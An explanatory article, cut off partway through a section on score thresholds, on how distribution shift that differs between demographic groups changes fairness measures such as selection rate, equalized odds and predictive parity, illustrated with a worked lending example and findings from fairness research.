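# Distribution shift that differs between demographic groups, and the fairness gaps it produces

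## What does it mean for data to drift more for one group than for another?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a statistical model (the source) and the data people later apply it to (the target). Shift that builds up over time is usually called drift. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use such models to sort people. A developer can check in advance whether a model treats two demographic groups alike, but only on the source data. If the target data differs from the source more for one group than for the other, the model can treat the groups unequally even though nobody has changed it.

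Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024), in *Is it Still Fair?*, use the term "differential drift" for data that drifts more for one group than for another. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give the example of a hospital that trains a disease-risk model on data from 2019 and tunes it until its error rates match across groups. By 2023, the disease has become much more common in one group but not in another. Whether the model is still fair depends on the hospital's measure of fairness and on exactly what has changed about the patients.

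### The lending example

A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns one of two decisions. Most classifiers compute a score first. The user picks a threshold and gives the positive decision to everyone whose score reaches it. With a lower threshold, more of the people who merit the positive decision receive it, and so do more of those who do not.

Take a lender who sorts applicants into a low, a middle and a high band. In the low band 20 per cent of applicants would repay a loan, in the middle band 50 per cent, in the high band 80 per cent. The threshold lies between low and middle, so the lender approves the middle and high bands. Applicants belong to group A or group B, and at the start a third of each group falls into each band. With 300 applicants per group, 150 would repay and 150 would default. The lender approves 200, of whom 130 repay and 70 default,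 and turns away 100, of whom 20 would have repaid. (A real lender never learns that last number, because nobody repays a loan they did not get.)

In the table below, Y is the true outcome, with 1 for repayment, and X is the set of recorded characteristics, here only the band.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group who would repay, P(Y=1 \| group) | 150/300 = 0.50 |
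| Selection rate | Share of the group who get a loan | 200/300 = 0.667 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of repayers who get a loan | 130/150 = 0.867 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of defaulters who get a loan | 70/150 = 0.467 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of borrowers who repay | 130/200 = 0.65 |
| Overall error rate | Approved defaulters plus rejected repayers, as a share of the group | 90/300 = 0.30 |

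Some papers call the base rate the prevalence or qualification rate, and the selection rate the acceptance rate. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on one of these measures, and it means little without the name of the measure and the order of subtraction. In the lending example, the gap is always A's value minus B's.

Three group criteria recur in the literature, and each requires a gap of zero on a different measure. Demographic parity means equal selection rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages matched. They also pointed out that it rules out even a flawless predictor when the groups default at different rates. They proposed equalized odds instead, which means equal TPR and equal FPR. A weaker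 version, equal opportunity, requires only equal TPR, so that people who will repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. The third criterion, predictive parity, means equal PPV, so that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups.

These criteria can conflict even before anything drifts. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked this out for COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica had found a much higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. The company behind the score answered that it satisfied predictive parity. Both findings were correct, and one followed from the other, because within any group with base rate p

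FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The lending numbers fit: 1 × 0.35/0.65 × 0.867 = 0.467. Now give one group a base rate of 0.40 and leave its PPV and TPR where they were, and its FPR has to be 0.311. In Chouldechova's data 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPV forced unequal error rates. (The "positive" decision there is a high-risk label, a burden, whereas in lending it is a benefit. A high FPR is bad news for defendants and good news, at least in the short run, for applicants who will default.)

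The conflict does not arise for groups A and B because they start out identical, with a gap of zero on every measure. Any gap that appears later in the example therefore comes from drift alone.

### Three kinds of change within a group

Researchers have not named these changes consistently. "Covariate shift" dates from about 2000. The general term "dataset shift" arrived with Quiñonero-Candela (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a collection of chapters by several authors. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, listed six other labels for the same general idea, including "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Some authors defined it so that the link between characteristics and outcome stays the same, while another definition had that link changing.

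The simplest way through is to write down what there is to change. For one group, the data consist of characteristics and outcomes together, and their joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y | group) = P(X | group) × P(Y | X, group)

P(X, Y | group) = P(Y | group) × P(X | Y, group)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X | group) while P(Y | X, group) stays the same. For example, group A's applicants might move from the middle band to the low band while the repayment rate within each band stays the same. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua et al., 2022) gives the example of a population whose socioeconomic situation changes with the economy.

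Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X, group), the probability of an outcome given a person's features and group. Suppose each band holds as many of group A's applicants as before, but those in the middle band now repay 40 per cent of the time instead of 50. Barrainkua and colleagues mention patients whose illness progresses differently because of a new medicine or a change in natural resistance.

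Base-rate shift is a change in P(Y | group) while P(X | Y, group) stays the same. For example, more of A's applicants repay, but the repayers are still spread over the low, middle and high bands in the ratio 2 : 5 : 8, and the defaulters in the ratio 8 : 5 : 2. Other papers call this label shift, prior probability shift or target drift. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) uses "label shift" more broadly, to include changes in how clinicians assign the labels.

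A group's base rate can change without base-rate shift. If 30 of A's 100 middle-band applicants drop into the low band, repayers in the group fall from 150 to 141 and the base rate falls from 0.50 to 0.47. This is covariate shift, because the chance of repaying within each band hasn't changed. A true base-rate shift, however, can also meet the literal definition of concept shift. If one lifts A's base rate to 0.60, the chance of repaying in the middle band also rises, from 0.5 to 0.6. It is more useful to call a change base-rate shift whenever P(X | Y, group) stays the same, and to keep "concept shift" for other changes in the chance of repaying given band.

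Which factor is likely to stay stable depends on the direction of causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore defined covariate shift only for problems where the characteristics cause the outcome, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prior probability shift only for problems where the outcome causes the characteristics, as a disease causes symptoms. Lending does not fit neatly into either class. Income and debts plausibly cause repayment, which points to covariate shift, but Asiaee and Aryan list creditworthiness indicators among the things that can stay stable given default status, which fits prior probability shift.

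Pure cases may also be uncommon. Barrainkua and colleagues wrote that most shifts in real settings are compound, meaning that both factors change at once, and Schrouff and colleagues found a compound shift when they tested a skin-condition model at a new site. A decade before Barrainkua's paper, in 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues had thought that compound shifts were rarer than the pure types and impossible to solve. The pure types are still the right place to start, because each affects the six measures differently.

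### When only the size of a group changes

All three shifts happen within a group, whereas what the literature calls demographic shift is a change in the groups' shares of the population. Suppose group A shrinks from half of all applicants to a tenth, while P(X, Y | group) stays the same in both groups. If the lender keeps the old rule, each group keeps its selection rate, TPR, FPR, PPV and error rate, so the gaps between the groups don't change. The conditions that Schrouff and colleagues give for stable gaps also hold in this case. A demographic-parity gap stays the same if the model's inputs keep the same distribution within each group, and an equalized-odds gap stays the same if they do so within each group and outcome.

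Any figure pooled over the whole population does move, sometimes by a lot. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked the number needed to screen, the inverse of PPV, for a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. From February 2021, when the hospital began applying the model to a much broader set of patients, the median was 136 overall but 22 among the original kind of patient. Someone who watched only the pooled figure would have concluded that the model had collapsed. These were clinical populations, not demographic groups, but the arithmetic is the same.

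According to *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022), however, fairness guarantees often fail when some subgroups become more or less common. This need not be a contradiction, because the subgroup that grows may cut across the groups being compared. For example, if young people come to make up more of group A, and young applicants sit in lower bands, then A's own distribution changes, which for the lender is a covariate shift in A.

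Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, build a whole account of fairness on changes in group composition: a predictor is fair if its predictions remain stable when the composition changes. For two groups the connection to the usual gap takes one line. If A makes up a share w of all applicants, the pooled selection rate is

w × (A's selection rate) + (1 − w) × (B's selection rate),

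and the slope of this expression in w is A's rate minus B's, which is the demographic-parity gap. With no gap, the pooled rate is indifferent to who applies. With a gap of −0.10, each ten-point rise in A's share lowers it by one point. So the size of the groups can expose a gap that already exists, but it takes a change within a group to create one.

### Drift of different sizes

Researchers have formalised unequal change within groups in several ways, and in the simplest, only one group changes. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) defines asymmetric covariate shift as a change in P(X | group) for one group but not the other, with P(Y | X, group) constant in both. In its advertising example, small and medium-sized businesses spend less on advertisements than large ones, so they are underrepresented in the training data, and later clicks on their advertisements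 look less like that data. This kind of shift can occur without any change in the world if the source of the training data captured one group poorly.

Salazar, Gama and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift*, do the same for concept shift, where P(Y | X, group) changes over time for one group but not for the others. Their example is a region where marginalised communities gain access to financial services and more of their members apply for loans. This fits their definition only in part. More applicants from a community is a demographic shift, and a different mix of applicants within it is a covariate shift. Concept shift occurs only if the new applicants repay at a different rate from earlier applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Their warning that such drift is hard to detect still holds. If group A makes up a tenth of the lender's applicants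 and its error rate rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the overall error rate rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, which few lenders would notice.

In practice both groups usually drift somewhat. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) therefore measure drift with a vector, a list with one entry per group. Each entry is the distance between that group's source and target distributions of X and Y together. Any measure of distance will do if it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Total variation distance meets both conditions, and in the lending example it is the share of a group that has changed band. If 30 of A's 300 applicants and 15 of B's 300 drop from the middle band to the low one, the vector is (0.10, 0.05).

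Chen and colleagues use the vector to bound how unfair the model could become, given a ceiling on each entry. They also prove that if every entry is zero, no disparity can change. The converse is false, because a group's data can move without affecting a given measure. For instance, when applicants move from the middle band to the high one, the selection rate stays the same because the lender approves both bands.

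Deho and colleagues reduce the vector to one number, which they call differential drift. They subtract the unprivileged group's drift from the privileged group's to see whether the result tracks later unfairness. They calculate fairness gaps in the opposite order, unprivileged minus privileged, which shows why the order always needs stating. In the lending example, A minus B is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.

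These definitions all concern the data. Davis and colleagues instead define fairness drift by the model's results, as differential performance drift across subpopulations. This amounts to a change over time in a deployed model's fairness gap. They raise it as an open question for hospitals, including whether a hospital should suspend a tool when its fairness changes. Differential drift in the data is one possible cause of fairness drift, so the two should have different names.

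### From two changes to one gap

The step from the groups' separate changes to the gap is pure arithmetic. For any measure,

later gap = earlier gap + (change in group 1's measure) − (change in group 2's measure),

where each change is the later value minus the earlier one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, introduced this as a way to take apart the fairness gap of a model at a new site, and applied it to a chest X-ray model whose errors had risen for both sexes but more for women. They write the changes as earlier minus later, so their signs look different, but the content is the same.

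Take the drift from before. A's approvals fall from 200 to 170, so its selection rate goes from 0.667 to 0.567, a change of −0.10. B's fall from 200 to 185, a change of −0.05. The earlier gap was zero, and the later gap, A minus B, is

0 + (−0.10) − (−0.05) = −0.05.

The lender's rule satisfied demographic parity on the old data, but it now selects group A at a rate five percentage points lower than group B's.

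The sign of a fairness gap matters because it shows which group is behind. Chen and colleagues measure a violation of demographic parity by adding up absolute differences, and Asiaee and Aryan take the largest absolute difference. Both measures are convenient when the question is only how unfair a model is, but if a gap moves from −0.05 to +0.05, they give the same value before and after, although the group that was behind is now ahead.

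Suppose next that 30 applicants in each group drop from middle to low. Both selection rates fall by 0.10, so the gap remains at its starting value of zero. Demographic parity still holds, even though 60 people who would have had a loan under the old conditions now don't. A fairness gap measures only the difference between the groups' losses, so a lender who tracks the gap also has to track each group's selection rate.

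However, drift of equal size does not guarantee this result. If 30 of A's applicants drop from middle to low while 30 of B's climb from low to middle, the vector is (0.10, 0.10) and the differential drift is zero. But A's selection rate falls to 0.567 and B's rises to 0.767, so the gap is −0.20, four times the gap when A drifted twice as far as B.

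## What happens when base rates change at different speeds?

Suppose next that the number of applicants who would repay changes by different amounts in the two groups, while repayers and defaulters in each group look the same on paper as they always did. Group A's base rate falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and group B's rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Repayers still divide 2 : 5 : 8 over the three bands, and defaulters 8 : 5 : 2. The 300 applicants in each group now divide like this:

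| | Low | Middle | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repayers | 16 | 40 | 64 | 120 |
| A, defaulters | 96 | 60 | 24 | 180 |
| B, repayers | 24 | 60 | 96 | 180 |
| B, defaulters | 64 | 40 | 16 | 120 |

This example is a base-rate shift that differs between groups, which Asiaee and Aryan analyse in detail under the name "group-conditional prior probability shift". Their definition requires the characteristics of repayers and of defaulters to stay fixed within each group, whereas the ordinary definition of label shift requires this only of the population as a whole. When base rates change differently across groups, a shift can meet their definition but not the ordinary one. A's share of all repayers has fallen here from a half to two-fifths. If A's repayers typically earned less than B's, the average repayer would now earn more, although neither group's repayers had changed.

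### Why the true and false positive rates stay the same

The lender's decision depends only on the band. Of A's 120 remaining repayers, 104 are in the middle or high band, which is 0.867 of them, exactly as when it was 130 out of 150. Of A's 180 defaulters, 84 are in those bands, or 0.467, again as before. The same holds for any classifier, because within a group

P(approved | Y, group) = sum over all x of P(approved | x, group) × P(x | Y, group).

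The first factor is the decision rule, which the lender has not changed. The second is the distribution of characteristics among repayers or among defaulters, which base-rate shift by definition does not change. The base rate doesn't appear in the sum, so it can't affect the result.

Asiaee and Aryan prove this for any score and any thresholds, including different thresholds for different groups. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds before the shift therefore still satisfies it afterwards, and any violation stays the same size. The result also applies to the chance that a random repayer outscores a random defaulter, a common measure of how well a score ranks people. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about equalized odds in 2022. So the hospital that matched its error rates across groups in 2019 can expect them to still match in 2023, as long as patients with and without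 the disease each look as they did in 2019.

Because of this stability, Asiaee and Aryan consider equalized odds an attractive criterion wherever people expect base rates to change unequally. The stability is an advantage, but it also means that equalized odds cannot reveal such a change. In the lending example, the default rate among A's borrowers has risen from 35 to 45 per cent, and a lender who monitors only TPR and FPR would not detect the rise.

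### What the base rate does change

Two sorts of applicant get loans, repayers whom the lender rightly approves and defaulters whom the lender wrongly approves. Adding them up gives

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR,

or, rearranged,

selection rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR).

With the lender's numbers, the selection rate is 0.467 + 0.40 × base rate. A ten-point change in the base rate moves the selection rate by only four points, because the lender also approves many defaulters. A's selection rate falls to 0.627 and B's rises to 0.707.

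PPV is the repayers' part of that sum divided by the whole:

PPV = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR).

This is Chouldechova's equation again, solved for PPV. It gives 104/188 = 0.553 for A and 156/212 = 0.736 for B.

| Measure | Both groups before | A after | B after | Gap after (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| TPR | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0 |
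| FPR | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0 |
| Selection rate | 0.667 | 0.627 | 0.707 | −0.08 |
| PPV | 0.65 | 0.553 | 0.736 | −0.183 |
| Overall error rate | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.267 | +0.067 |

The PPV gap is more than twice the selection-rate gap. The selection rate changes linearly with the base rate, but PPV does not. Asiaee and Aryan warn that small changes can have large effects when base rates move toward extreme values, but for a classifier that does better than chance, this is true only at the low end. If the lender's base rate rose from 0.10 to 0.20, PPV would rise by about 15 points, but a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 would add only 6. Unequal drift therefore threatens predictive parity most when the positive outcome is rare, as it is in most disease screening.

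The last row of the table needs some care. Asiaee and Aryan describe fairness criteria "based on error rates" as invariant under this kind of shift. That is right for TPR and FPR, but wrong for the overall error rate, which their own formula for a classifier's risk shows to depend on the base rate:

overall error rate = base rate × (1 − TPR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

The lender wrongly rejects 13 per cent of repayers and wrongly approves 47 per cent of defaulters, so the group with more defaulters has a higher error rate. A stricter lender, who approves only the high band, wrongly rejects 47 per cent of repayers and wrongly approves 13 per cent of defaulters, so the group with more repayers has a higher error rate. After the same drift, the stricter lender's error rate is 0.267 in A and 0.333 in B. When base rates change, a classifier's overall error rate stays the same only if its error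 rates for positives and negatives are equal.

### When equal selection rates can survive

Demographic parity can survive a change in base rates, but only by coincidence. Suppose the two selection rates are equal before the change and equal again after it. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

(change in A's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in A) = (change in B's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in B).

Asiaee and Aryan derive an impossibility theorem from this. If a classifier does better than chance in both groups, it can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates only if the ratio of the groups' base-rate changes equals the inverse of the ratio of their TPR − FPR values.

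In the lending example, TPR − FPR is 0.40 in both groups, so the two base rates have to change by the same number of points in the same direction to keep parity. If both fall to 0.40, both selection rates fall to 0.627 and the gap stays at zero. If TPR − FPR were half as large in B as in A, B's base rate would have to fall twice as far as A's to keep parity. If only one group's base rate changes, parity breaks.

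Asiaee and Aryan also state the condition more loosely in a remark, saying that parity survives if both base rates change by the same proportion. A counterexample shows that a proportional change isn't enough. Suppose group A has a base rate of 0.50, a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.40, and group B has a base rate of 0.25, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.50. Both selection rates are 0.60. If both base rates rise by a fifth, to 0.60 and 0.30, the selection rates become 0.64 and 0.62, so parity no longer holds. Raising both by ten percentage points, as the theorem requires, would have kept the selection rates equal at 0.64.

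A second theorem in the same paper covers predictive parity, and here too equality can survive only under special conditions. The condition is easiest to see in odds, the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default:

odds of repayment among borrowers = odds of repayment in the group × TPR/FPR.

Each group's TPR/FPR is fixed, so if PPV was equal across groups before the shift, it stays equal only if the odds of repayment change by the same factor in both. When group A's base rate falls from 0.50 to 0.40, its odds fall from 1 to 2/3. A group that started at 0.80, with odds of 4, would have to end at odds of 8/3, or a base rate of 0.727, a fall of about seven percentage points compared with A's ten. Preserving demographic parity requires the groups' base rates to change by percentage-point amounts in a fixed ratio, while preserving predictive parity requires their odds to change by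 the same factor, so a shift that preserves one will usually break the other.

### How large the gap can become

A lender who can't predict the changes may still be able to put a ceiling on them. For base-rate shift, Chen and colleagues measure each group's drift by the absolute change in its base rate and prove, for two groups, that

later demographic-parity gap ≤ earlier gap + (A's largest change × |TPR − FPR| in A) + (B's largest change × |TPR − FPR| in B),

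with both gaps taken as absolute values. (For more groups, they add the differences over all pairs, and the drift terms are multiplied by the number of groups minus one.) If the lender is sure that neither base rate will move by more than 0.10, the bound is 0 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

The drift in the example reaches this bound exactly because A's base rate fell and B's rose. If both had fallen by 0.10, the true gap would have been zero, but the bound would still have been 0.08 because the formula uses the size of each change and not its direction. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where group members become qualified or stop being qualified depending on which has benefited them more under the classifier. The bound was close to the true gap when the groups' selection rates moved in opposite directions and too high when they moved together. A lender with reason to think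 that the same economic conditions drive both groups' repayment could therefore get a better estimate from the selection-rate formula and a few guesses at the new base rates.

Chen and colleagues also tested the bound on about 1.6 million American census records from 2014 to 2018. They trained classifiers on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to the same state's 2018 data, with men and women as the groups. The income label had shifted more than any of the characteristics, with a score of 0.1 against less than 0.01. The bound overestimated the change in the demographic-parity gap, as an upper bound should, by less than a factor of ten. It is therefore usable as a warning that the gap may change, but is too loose to forecast by how much. The shift in the label does not prove that P(X | Y, group) stayed fixed, and Chen and colleagues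 treat that assumption as only approximately satisfied.

### Why accurate models are more exposed

TPR − FPR, which appears in both the formula and the bound, also measures how well a classifier separates positives from negatives. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy trades off directly against any guarantee that its demographic parity will carry over to new data. A lender who approves two-thirds of applicants at random keeps equal selection rates however the base rates change. But a lender with perfect foresight approves everyone who will repay and no one else, so any gap in base rates becomes an equal gap in selection rates.

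However, the only downside of accuracy is its effect on selection rates. The table below shows four rules under the same drift as before, with A at 0.40 and B at 0.60.

| Rule | TPR | FPR | Selection-rate gap (A − B) | PPV gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random approval of two-thirds | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | −0.20 |
| The lender's rule | 0.867 | 0.467 | −0.08 | −0.183 |
| A sharper rule | 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.16 | −0.096 |
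| Perfect foresight | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

As the rules improve, the gap in selection rates grows and the gap in PPV shrinks. When base rates are unequal, a better model therefore moves a lender further from demographic parity but closer to predictive parity. The random rule keeps selection rates equal only by ignoring all information about the applicants, which few people would call fair to those who would repay.

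### The 2026 experiments

Asiaee and Aryan first tested their formulas on artificial data with two features and two groups. They trained with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, then varied the base rates from 0.1 and 0.7 at one end to 0.7 and 0.1 at the other. The equalized-odds gap, which adds the absolute differences in TPR and in FPR, stayed at about 0.03 throughout. The demographic-parity gap ranged from near zero, where the base rates matched, to more than 0.2 at the largest shift. The PPV gap followed a curve, and the formulas' predictions closely matched the measurements.

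In one setting, the two groups swapped base rates, one rising from 0.3 to 0.5 and the other falling from 0.5 to 0.3. After the swap, the unchanged classifier had a demographic-parity gap of 0.106, a PPV gap of 0.144 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.029. Because these gaps are absolute values, the demographic-parity gap is easy to misread as damage done by the drift. TPR and FPR were nearly equal across the groups, so the selection-rate formula implies a gap of roughly similar size in the opposite direction before the swap. The drift therefore probably changed which group had the lower selection rate more than it changed the size of the gap.

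They then turned to the Adult dataset, about 48,000 records from an American census, with gender as the group and high income as the outcome. By resampling people within each combination of gender and income, they could set the base rates at will while keeping P(X | Y, group) fixed. These are the results without any repair:

| Setting | Base rates in the two groups | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|
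| Convergent | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 |
| Moderate | 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 |
| Divergent | 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.216 |

The gap grows as the base rates move apart, as the theory predicts, but it is still 0.149 when they differ by only five points. If TPR and FPR were the same for both genders, a five-point difference could produce a gap of at most 0.05. Most of the 0.149 must therefore come from unequal TPR or FPR, which no change in base rates would remove.

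The size of the change in the gap is harder to explain. The classifier was right 84.6 per cent of the time in the moderate setting. By the selection-rate formula, the gap for a fixed classifier with that accuracy should differ by at least 0.12 between the convergent and divergent settings, but the reported gaps differ by only 0.067. The runs probably differed in something besides the base rates, so the Adult results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

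In both experiments, Asiaee and Aryan also generated or resampled the data so that the key assumption held: P(X | Y, group) could not change. Under that condition, the stability of equalized odds follows algebraically. The experiments confirm that the formulas work on finite samples, but they don't show whether real base rates ever change this way.

### When the assumption fails

The usual argument for the assumption, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also gives, is that diseases cause symptoms. If flu becomes more common, more people have it, but each of them coughs as much as flu patients did before.

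However, many conditions have no sharp boundary, and for these the argument is weaker, even though the disease still causes the symptoms. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) considers diseases defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as diabetes by fasting glucose. A test with measurement error mostly misclassifies people whose true value is near the cut-off. If glucose levels rise in the whole population, more people have diabetes, but more of them are also well past the cut-off, and more of the healthy are just below it, so TPR and FPR both rise. In the paper's simulation, sensitivity (the medical name for TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR) varied by about 30 per cent as prevalence changed.

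A test's sensitivity can depend on how severity is distributed, even at a fixed base rate. With a fifth of people ill, the simulated test had a sensitivity of 85 per cent when severity had a continuous, single-peaked distribution across the population, and 98 per cent when the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated clusters. For real tests, Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which had a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity.

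Even with the right base rate, the PPV formula can still give a wrong result if the TPR and FPR come from patients unlike those being tested. In a hypothetical example from the same article, a doctor considers a test for bacterial infection in a practice where 10 per cent of patients with respiratory symptoms have one. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic. It found sensitivity and specificity of 97 per cent, which would give a PPV of 78 per cent in the doctor's practice. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent, which would give a PPV of only 50 per cent.

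A condition can also become milder on average as it becomes more common. *Trends Over Time in the Prevalence of Autism* (Furnier, Gangnon and Durkin, 2025) used records of American eight-year-olds from 2000 to 2016. Autism with mild, borderline or no significant difficulties in everyday functioning rose from 5.1 to 17.6 per 1,000 children, while autism with moderate to profound difficulties fell from 1.5 to 1.2. If a questionnaire detected 90 per cent of autistic children with moderate to profound difficulties and half of the others, this change in mix alone would have lowered its TPR from 0.59 to 0.53. *Temporal Changes in Effect Sizes*, an analysis of 11 earlier meta-analyses, gives more direct evidence that the characteristics of diagnosed people changed. Seven measured differences between people with and without autism shrank over time, five significantly.

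Base rates can change faster in one group than in another. Sadik, Lundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010*, found that new adult diagnoses rose faster among women than among men in both the United Kingdom and Sweden. British men had the higher rate in 2010, but by 2023 there were 10.2 new diagnoses per 10,000 person-years among women and 6.7 among men. The share of newly diagnosed British adults with a history of anxiety doubled, from 29 to 58 per cent, and the share with a history of epilepsy fell from 10 to 4 per cent. For a model that predicts diagnoses from medical records, the base rates would have changed unequally and the profile of diagnosed patients would have changed too, so equalized odds would not be guaranteed to hold. Sadik and colleagues leave open whether doctors have become better at recognising autism or have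 broadened what they count as autism. If the model is trained to predict the recorded diagnosis, either explanation would violate the assumption that diagnosed patients have the same profile over time.

In the lender example, when A's base rate falls to 0.40, the group has 30 fewer repayers and 30 more defaulters. For the ratios to stay the same, as assumed, 16 of the lost repayers must come from the high band and 16 of the new defaulters must appear in the low band. That could happen if the mix of applicants changes, with would-be repayers from every band borrowing elsewhere and would-be defaulters taking their place. It is much less plausible if the same people apply as before and some lose their jobs after getting the loan, because their bands would stay the same while the chance of repaying within a band would change.

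## What happens when the people assessed change more in one group?

Now suppose that the applicants themselves change. A large employer closes, say, and group A's applicants become poorer. Instead of a third in each band, half of them are now in the low band, 30 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent in the high band. Within each band the chance of repaying is still 20, 50 or 80 per cent, and group B has not changed at all. This is a covariate shift in A alone. Its 300 applicants now divide like this:

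| | Low | Middle | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repayers | 30 | 45 | 48 | 123 |
| A, defaulters | 120 | 45 | 12 | 177 |

The lender still approves the middle and high bands, so A's approvals fall from 200 to 150. A's base rate also falls, to 0.41, because fewer applicants are in the bands where most people repay. For comparison, the last column of the next table shows what A's results would have been if a base-rate shift had produced the same 0.41.

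| Measure | A before, and B throughout | A after the covariate shift | Gap after (A − B) | A after a base-rate shift to 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
| Selection rate | 0.667 | 0.50 | −0.167 | 0.631 |
| TPR | 0.867 | 0.756 | −0.111 | 0.867 |
| FPR | 0.467 | 0.322 | −0.145 | 0.467 |
| PPV | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.563 |
| Overall error rate | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.33 |

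Both kinds of shift reduce the number of repayers in A by the same amount, but the covariate shift lowers the selection rate more than four times as much as the other shift does, and PPV only about a third as much. A lender who knows only that A's base rate has dropped by nine points can't tell which gap to expect.

### Why the error rates move when the link to repayment has not

TPR depends on how A's repayers are spread over the bands, and Bayes' rule gives that spread:

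P(X | Y, group) = P(Y | X, group) × P(X | group) / P(Y | group).

Under covariate shift, the first factor on the right stays the same but the second changes, so the left side generally changes too. Before the shift, 20 of A's 150 repayers (13 per cent) were in the low band. Now 30 of 123 (24 per cent) are. Because the lender turns away the low band, TPR falls by 11 percentage points. The low band's share of A's defaulters also rises, from 53 to 68 per cent, which lowers FPR. The guarantee that Asiaee and Aryan give for equalized odds therefore covers base-rate shift but not covariate shift.

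Yet the lender treats each individual exactly as before. Middle-band applicants from A and B still get loans and are equally likely to repay them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) discusses this as "infra-marginality". Whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, those it only just accepts or rejects. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin, so groups with different distributions of risk will typically have different error rates even under a single threshold. The TPR gap of −0.111 is therefore not evidence that the lender has become stricter with A. It does reflect a real loss, because the lender now turns away almost a quarter of the people in A who would have repaid.

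A better model would not necessarily remove the gap. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible predictor need not have equal TPR and FPR across groups under covariate shift, where the groups differ in their characteristics but the same characteristics predict the same outcome in both. They compare groups at a single moment, not over time, but A and B fit this case after the drift. Telling the model who belongs to which group would not help either, because group membership adds no information about repayment once the model knows the band.

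The best predictor stays calibrated in both groups, so a score of 0.5 still means a 50 per cent chance of repayment for an applicant from either. Pfohl and colleagues find that a cruder predictor is not guaranteed to stay calibrated. The lender's yes-or-no decision is a crude predictor because it lumps the middle and high bands together. Approved applicants used to have a 65 per cent chance of repaying, but those in A now come mostly from the middle band and have a 62 per cent chance. The stricter lender, who approves only the high band, has a PPV of 0.80 in both groups whatever the mix of applicants.

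A's overall error rate falls relative to B's because A's middle band has shrunk. The lender misjudges about half of the applicants in that band, but only 20 per cent of those in the low and high bands. A comparison based only on accuracy would show A slightly better served than B, even though A has just lost a quarter of its loans.

### Where the threshold lies

Three bands are too coarse to show how much the position of the threshold matters. Suppose instead that the lender scores each applicant, and that scores in both groups start out normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Group A's scores then change in one of three ways, while group B's don't change. The second column gives the total variation distance between A's old and new scores.

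| Change in A's scores | Distance | Selection rate, cut-off at 0 | Selection rate, cut-off at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0.023 |
| Mean falls by 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.309 | 0.006 |
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.691 | 0.067 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 0.32 | 0.500 | 0.159 |

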